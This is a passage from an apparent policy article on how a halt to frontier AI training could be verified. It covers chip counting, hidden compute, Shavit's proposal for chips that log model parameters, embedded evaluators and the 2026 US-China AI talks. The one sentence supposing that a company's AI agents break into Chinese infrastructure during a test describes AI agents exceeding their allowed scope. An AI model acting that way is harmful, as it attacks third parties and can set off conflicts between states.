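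Counting chips has the same problem as counting plutonium. Suppose a country owns 10 million advanced AI chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 1% is 100,000 chips. In 2025, a run of 10²⁷ operations needed twice that many to finish in three months, so the missing chips could complete one in about six months. Inspectors would therefore need to look for hidden sites as well as audit known ones, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq.

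Inspectors could easily check that a data centre was switched off, but few governments would accept a shutdown, because companies use the same chips to serve customers. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish training from ordinary use. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed chips that occasionally save a copy of a model's parameters while they work. Inspectors could later compare these copies with the developer's account of its training to see whether the developer had left anything out. No country has yet adopted such a system, and older chips would lack the feature.

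Amodei would rely on embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators could see internal use and experiments that satellites can't. But American and Chinese laboratories would have to let in evaluators whom the other government trusted, and both governments would suspect them of spying. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* conceded that the world doesn't yet have the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier research.

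A halt on only the largest training runs would be easier to verify than one on all dangerous research, but it would miss more, since developers could keep improving existing models through smaller runs and better algorithms. Perplexity limits like those OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed could cover some of those improvements, but inspectors would need access to the models to measure perplexity.

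### The talks between the United States and China

In late September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they have not begun to discuss halting research. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, but the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

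A channel between the United States and China for AI incidents would be useful even if the two countries never agreed to slow down. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure during a test, the American government would need a quick way to show that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the channel's usefulness depends on details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defined an incident and who would answer at each end.

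On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Both statements concern how people use AI systems, and neither would stop a company from training a more capable one.

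Neither government seems ready to go much further. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep America's lead over China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports to China. His plan therefore asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to hardware.

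Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but smaller steps may be possible. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected China and the United States to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Tests that both countries' officials trust would be one of the things needed for an agreement on when a halt should begin or end.
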